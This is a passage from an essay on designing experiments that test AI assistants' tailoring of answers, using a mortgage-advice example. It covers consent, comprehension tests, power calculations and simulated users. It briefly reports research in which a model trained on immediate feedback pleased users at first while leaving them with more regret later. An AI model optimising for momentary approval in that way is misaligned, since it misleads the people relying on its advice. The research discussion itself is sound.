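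The company can learn little from an invitation about people who already use custom instructions, like the mortgage shopper. It would have to stop applying the instructions for some of these people and use the best single style instead. Each person should keep the same assignment for weeks, because switching between conversations would produce carry-over and look like a fault. People who dislike the change must be able to undo it, and many will. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) shows that researchers can still estimate an effect if everyone who rejects the assigned option returns to the one they said they preferred. The estimate then applies to people who were willing to accept something else. If some users switch to a third style instead, the method no longer works.

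Companies routinely test different versions of a product without asking, which may be acceptable for a default tone that nobody has chosen, but they should ask permission before ignoring a user's written instructions. OpenAI tells users that custom instructions apply to every chat, and secretly suspending them would make that statement false. The request should explain that the assistant may not follow users' style settings for some weeks and that they can leave the experiment at any time. Kelley and colleagues argue that people who refuse personalisation should not be unfairly disadvantaged, and the same should apply to people who refuse the experiment.

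Users who consent to the experiment may care less about their settings than those who refuse. This would limit whom the results apply to, but it doesn't justify experimenting on people who said no. Those who consent may also watch for the change, which the company can reduce by not telling them when it will happen.

Some instructions should stay in force even for volunteers, such as a blind man's request for no charts, a note about an allergy, or a request not to mention a particular person. The company would need to separate these from ordinary preferences before the experiment starts, and keep following any it is unsure about. It should also keep important warnings in every version, so that the experiment doesn't cause someone to lose money on a mortgage, for example.

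Sham tailoring is harder to justify in a live product. Sandra and colleagues tested healthy volunteers to avoid deceiving seriously ill people, and told them all the truth after collecting the data. If a company told a real borrower that mortgage advice written for a stranger was tailored to his finances, he might act on it before anyone corrected him. Researchers can study the same question more safely with fictional borrowers and participants who have agreed in advance that some descriptions may be untrue.

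The table shows what each design can establish if the researchers measure both ratings and outcomes.

| Design | What it identifies | What it cannot identify |
|---|---|---|
| Record preferences, then randomise style | How each preference group does with each style | Whether people would choose the style they say they prefer |
| Preferred style against the opposite style | Whether a match beats a mismatch | Whether matching beats one good style for everybody |
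| Preferred style against the best single style | The value of matching | Whether the gain comes from fit, belief or feeling heard |
| Own answer against a donor's | Whether the fit to the person matters, apart from better writing | Whether one good answer would do as well for everybody |
| Real tailoring crossed with being told of tailoring | The separate effects of fit and belief | The effect of belief when people can see that the answer ignores their request |
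| Doubly randomised preference trial | Whether letting people choose beats the best single style and, with two styles, who benefits | Who benefits, if choosing has an effect of its own or there are more than two styles |
| Both styles for each person, in varying order | Short-term differences, with less noise from differences between people | Effects that carry over or build up slowly |
| Random invitation to write custom instructions | The effect of the offer and, with further assumptions, of use among people it persuades | The effect on people who would write instructions anyway or never would |
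| Random suspension of existing instructions, with consent | The effect on current users in everyday use | The effect on people who refuse to take part |

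## What should such a study measure, for how long and on how many people?

A study that gives some mortgage shoppers brief answers and others detailed ones needs to measure more than whether they liked the answers. Studies of AI tutors often lack such a measure. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 of them and found that most assessed how good the teaching looked. Only ten measured what people learned, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Some of the 88 were about building tutors and never set out to show learning, but of the 34 that reported some result for learners or their tasks, 24 didn't measure learning.

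### Testing what people understood

The study should test comprehension without the assistant, because help can raise people's scores while they have it and lower them afterwards. Bastani and colleagues studied about 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics, some of whom had unrestricted access to GPT-4. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with this access did 48% better on the practice problems than students without access, but 17% worse on an exam taken without it.

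*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar reversal among 55 people. Those with AI help scored 89% on a programming task, compared with 69% for those without. On an unaided quiz straight afterwards, the group that had used AI scored 41% and the other group 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%, so the delay made little difference. These experiments compared AI help with no help, so they aren't evidence about tailoring. But a study of tailoring could mislead in the same way if its test let people reread the assistant's answers.

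Testing people without the assistant is fair even though the mortgage shopper can usually consult it. He can't do so easily while a lender is talking to him, and he won't ask about a problem he hasn't noticed. Researchers can measure how well people do with and without the assistant by letting a random half use it during a short test, then testing everyone without it later. Trattner (2026) proposes this design for AI fact-checking tools in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*. Because the early test is also practice, Trattner suggests randomly choosing some people to skip it.

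Trattner recommends a delay of 7 to 14 days before the main test, and longer follow-ups for tools that people use repeatedly. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed students for seven weeks. All the students had the same kind of AI-assisted introduction, but those who then practised recalling the material did better than those who studied with AI however they chose. Researchers should therefore record what people do between the lesson and the test, because it can affect the results a good deal.

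The test should also include transfer questions, which ask people to apply what they learned to new cases. Someone who remembers that "the rate changes after five years" may not be able to work out what happens to a different borrower after two years. A harder transfer question could ask about a car loan with a low introductory rate. Researchers can also record whether people keep trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, some with an assistant that would give them the answer if they asked. Once they had to work alone, those who had been given the assistant solved fewer problems and gave up more readily.

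A test can also favour one style by accident. If only the detailed answers mention valuation fees, a question about those fees will favour them. If the test covers only the points in the brief answers, people who read the detailed ones get no credit for learning the rest. Someone who hasn't seen either version should therefore list what a borrower needs to know and write the questions from that list. Scores can then reflect both the extra useful content in detailed answers and how much easier brief answers make it to remember the essential points. Questions that rely on charts would favour people who had studied charts, so a fair test would mix formats.

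### Scoring decisions, including bad advice

A decision task needs a standard that researchers set in advance, such as how much more a chosen loan costs than the cheapest suitable one. It also needs some wrong advice, because if the assistant is always right, a style that makes people accept everything will look helpful. Trattner recommends varying the correctness of the advice independently of its style and the difficulty of the question, and reporting the results for right and wrong advice separately.

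Researchers should also check whether people's confidence is justified. They can ask for the probability that a choice is correct and calculate a Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Because the score also depends on how often people are right, researchers need to report accuracy alongside it. A slider that runs from "guessing" to "certain" won't do, since nobody knows what probability a position on it represents.

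Regret is informative only after people have had time to discover a mistake. Akbulut and colleagues asked about regret on the fifth day of their study, which is early to judge advice about a relationship. In *RLHS* (2025), people decided whether to buy something with an AI's help, rated their satisfaction, and rated it again after learning more about the consequences. Satisfaction fell significantly between the two ratings when the model had been trained on immediate feedback. A model trained on feedback that accounted for simulated consequences had slightly lower ratings at first, but the people who used it regretted their decisions less often.

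### Wellbeing and behaviour

Wellbeing questionnaires need to cover a period in which people were using the assistant. The WHO-5 asks about the past two weeks, so anyone who fills it in right after a first conversation is mostly describing life before the assistant. Researchers should also use several scales, as Kirk and colleagues did in their month-long trial, because each covers something the others could miss. For example, an assistant might cheer people up while they see less of their friends.

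The appeal of warm models faded over that month, so a study that ends after one or two conversations may mostly measure novelty. Helpfulness ratings, by contrast, stayed stable and barely differed between warm and distant models. Researchers should therefore survey participants about enjoyment and helpfulness separately, at the start of the study and again near the end.

What people report doing can also differ from what they do. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people whose AI had a memory didn't report sharing more about themselves than people in the control group. But the number of personal disclosures the researchers counted in the conversations rose faster from day to day in the memory group. They hadn't planned this analysis as a main test, so it needs repeating. Luettgau and colleagues relied on people's own reports of whether they had followed advice. A mortgage study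 could instead ask permission to check whether people compared lenders or missed payments.

Behaviour can be ambiguous too. At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. This group had reported more sadness about the conversations ending, which suggests attachment. But many people also said goodbye to the coldest model, and 15.8% of them felt worse afterwards, so a goodbye wasn't always a sign of a good relationship.

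### How many people?

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance, or "80% power", of detecting an effect if it exists. For this, the effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance from one study to the next. Suppose half of N people get the style they asked for and half get the other one. If d is the difference between the two halves in standard deviations, its standard error is 2 ÷ √N, so

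d = 2.8 × 2 ÷ √N

which gives N = 5.6² ÷ d², or about 31.4 ÷ d². If equal numbers of people want each style, a style that is better for everybody raises both averages equally and doesn't distort the comparison.

| True difference between matched and mismatched people | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| 0.31, the 2024 average for learning styles | 326 |
| 0.20 | 784 |
| 0.10 | 3,136 |
| 0.04, Hattie and O'Leary's average for learning styles | 19,600 |

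Even a study of 784 people could show only that matching beats mismatching on average. To show that matching beats giving everybody one style, researchers need to find a gain in both preference groups. If the true gain is 0.2 in each group, a study of 784 people would find both gains only about a quarter of the time. With 784 people in each group, it would find each gain 80% of the time but both only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Finding both 80% of the time takes about 2,100 people in total.

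These numbers seem to conflict with a well-known rule that detecting an interaction takes 16 times as many people as detecting a main effect. A main effect is a treatment's average effect, and an interaction is the difference between its effects on two groups. The statistician Andrew Gelman derives the rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). An interaction's standard error is twice that of a main effect, and Gelman assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. The interaction is then a quarter as large relative to its standard error, so detecting it takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

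The assumption about size doesn't fit a crossover. Suppose brief answers help people who want them by 0.2 and harm the others by 0.2. The main effect of brevity is zero, but the interaction is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4. Its standard error is 4 ÷ √N, so 80% power requires 0.4 = 2.8 × 4 ÷ √N, which again gives 784 people. The difference between matched and mismatched people is half the interaction and has half its standard error, so testing it also takes 784 people.

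Gelman's rule does apply if brief answers help people who want them by 0.25 and everyone else by 0.15. The main effect is then 0.2 and the interaction 0.1, and detecting the interaction takes 12,544 people, 16 times the 784 needed to detect the main effect. But a company wouldn't need to detect the interaction to decide whether offering a choice would improve learning, because both groups learn more from brief answers.

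Many studies are too small to detect even the interactions they look for. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 recent psychology studies and found that their median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%. Small studies that do find a significant result tend to overestimate the effect, by more than threefold on average in Gelman's example of a study with 10% power. In simulations for *When Do Interaction/Moderation Effects Stabilize in Linear Regression?*, 11% to 45% of estimates from samples of 100 or fewer had the wrong sign. Those simulations used measured traits, and randomly assigned treatments should give somewhat more reliable estimates.

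Errors in recording preferences mean the study needs even more people. If a fifth of people tick "brief" or "detailed" but belong in the other group, a true difference of 0.2 shrinks to 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12, and detecting it takes nearly 2,200 people instead of 784. Testing everyone beforehand reduces the number needed. If earlier scores correlate with later ones at r, that number is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it.

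### When tailoring changes few answers

Tailoring often doesn't change the answer. Someone who asks for detail may get the same answer as they would have without asking, because the default is already detailed. These people can't benefit from tailoring, but their outcomes still add random variation to a study.

Suppose tailoring changes the AI's answers for 40% of people and raises those people's test scores by 0.2 standard deviations. The average gain across everyone is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and detecting it takes 31.4 ÷ 0.08², or about 4,900 people. If researchers randomise only the people whose answers would change, the average gain is 0.2 and they need about 784. They would have to screen about 1,960 people to find them, but quickly comparing a tailored answer with an untailored one costs much less than teaching and testing someone.

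Before random assignment, researchers have to check whether tailoring changes the answers each person gets. Software can generate the tailored and standard answers for each person, and the study can include only people whose two answers differ by at least a preset amount. If researchers checked only the tailored group, they would be comparing a selected set of people with everybody else. The result would apply to people whose answers change, so a company would need to multiply it by 0.4, the share of users in that group, to estimate the benefit across all its users.

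### People who leave

Unequal dropout can make one group look better even when both would have scored the same. Suppose 100 people get brief answers and 100 get detailed ones, and both groups would average 65 on the final test if everybody took it. Ten people leave the brief group and 30 leave the detailed group, and those who leave would have averaged 55. The remaining people average 66.1 with brief answers and 69.3 with detailed ones. Detailed answers look better only because more low-scoring people left that group.

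Dropout can bias a comparison even when the rates are equal, because different kinds of people may leave each group. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, 9.75% of people dropped out after the first session, with no significant difference between the groups. This would be more reassuring if the people who left each group had also had similar scores at the start.

The best protection against bias from dropout is to invite everybody back for the final test, including people who have stopped using the assistant. If long answers make some people quit, that is an effect of long answers and belongs in the result. Researchers should compare people by the style they were assigned, then check how much the conclusion would change if the missing people had done unusually badly or well. If they expect 80% to finish, they should also recruit 25% more people than the sample size calculation requires.

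### Deciding in advance, and showing that nothing happened

A study that measures ten unrelated outcomes has a 40% chance of at least one false positive at the usual threshold. Researchers can guard against this by preregistering the study, which means publishing the main outcome, the comparison, the sample size and the rules for excluding people before they collect data. They can still change the plan if they disclose the change. Akbulut and colleagues, for instance, used one combined analysis of people's comfort with different advisers instead of several separate ones, and explained why.

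Researchers should also state the smallest effect that would matter, because a non-significant result doesn't show that tailoring has no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. If researchers decide that only effects of at least 0.2 in either direction matter, they can claim equivalence when the 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

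If the true effect is zero, an equivalence test needs 429 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect is smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, and 1,713 in each group for a bound of 0.1. A result can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. The month-long trial's result for warmth and emotional health would pass the test with either bound, while the learning-style experiment with 40 people would pass with neither.

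### Simulated users

Recruiting thousands of people is expensive, so researchers often have language models play the users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and seldom pushed back when the assistant made a mistake. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to real users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Simulated users also gave higher ratings than real people did, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale.

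Newer models won't necessarily fix this, because Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably more realistic. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), a smaller comparison with 30 people, also found that GPT-4o did not accurately simulate how people judged writing styles. In PRISM-X, simulated users ranked the models in roughly the right order but poorly predicted individuals' choices, which a study of tailoring depends on.

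Learning is even harder to simulate. A model playing a first-time buyer has already been trained on how mortgages work, so it can't show whether a brief answer would have taught a real buyer anything. Researchers can still use simulated users before a study begins to find broken software, brief answers that omit a warning, or settings that hardly change the answers.

### A specimen study of "brief or detailed"

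The following study would test whether people learn more about mortgages when an assistant follows their request for brief or detailed answers.

1. **Preparation.** A mortgage adviser who hasn't seen any of the answers lists what a first-time buyer needs to know and writes the test questions. The researchers preregister the study, with the delayed test score as the main outcome and 0.2 standard deviations as the smallest gain that matters.
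2. **Recruitment.** They recruit about 2,625 adults who hope to buy a first home, half of whom want brief answers and half detailed ones, and expect about 2,100 to finish. Everyone states a preference, takes a short test and the WHO-5, and answers some unrelated questions.
3. **Random assignment.** Within each preference group, half get brief answers and half get detailed ones. Both versions include the important warnings. The researchers tell everyone the same thing, that they are comparing answers of different lengths.
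4. **Use.** For two weeks, people ask the assistant about mortgages at home. They can ask follow-up questions or stop reading whenever they like. They rate enjoyment and helpfulness after the first session and again at the end.
5. **Delayed test.** Ten days later, everyone takes a new test without the assistant, including people who stopped using it. Some questions are about mortgages and others about unfamiliar loans.
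6. **Decisions.** People then choose loans for fictional borrowers and say how likely each choice is to be the cheapest. They see advice in their assigned style, which is wrong half the time, and can change their minds. The researchers correct the wrong advice before anyone leaves.
7. **Follow-up.** Three months later, people repeat the WHO-5 and say whether the answers prepared them for talking to lenders, whether anything surprised them and whether they regret a decision.

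With 2,100 people, the study could detect a gain of 0.2 in both groups. It would be less informative about wellbeing because, without adjusting for earlier scores, the smallest average difference it could reliably detect would be about 0.12, more than twice the gain that Luettgau and colleagues found from personal information. The regret results would be tentative, since few people will have taken out a mortgage within three months.

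### Reading the results

Each preference group needs a separate analysis. The table compares people who got the length they asked for with people in the same group who got the other length.

| | Learned more | Learned about the same | Learned less |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Liked it more** | The request helps them, and they can tell that they like the result. | Length is a matter of taste. Follow the request, but don't advertise it as a way to learn. | Their approval is misleading. Keep the setting, but find out what the answers are missing. |
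| **Liked it about the same** | The request helps, though ratings alone would not have shown it. | Length makes little difference. Follow the request because they made it. | Suggest the other length and explain why, but let them refuse. |
| **Liked it less** | It may help because it takes more effort. Explain this and see whether ratings recover. | They misjudged their own taste. Let them try both lengths and choose again. | They would be better off with the other length. Show it to them and ask again. |

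A result counts as "about the same" only if it passes an equivalence test. If the interval includes both zero and an effect that matters, the result is unresolved and does not fit anywhere in the table. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend "three-sided testing", a single procedure that checks whether an effect lies below, within or above the equivalence bounds.

The later satisfaction ratings should carry more weight than the early ones. If people prefer brief answers on the first day but not after two weeks, novelty probably explains the early result. If their ratings fall only after they talk to a lender, the answers may have left out something they needed.

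Researchers also need to compare the two groups on both ratings and test scores. Suppose each group gave higher ratings to the answer length it preferred, but both learned more from detailed answers. A company that collected only ratings would conclude that everyone should get the length they asked for. The test scores would show that people who want brief answers would learn less under this policy than if they got detailed ones.
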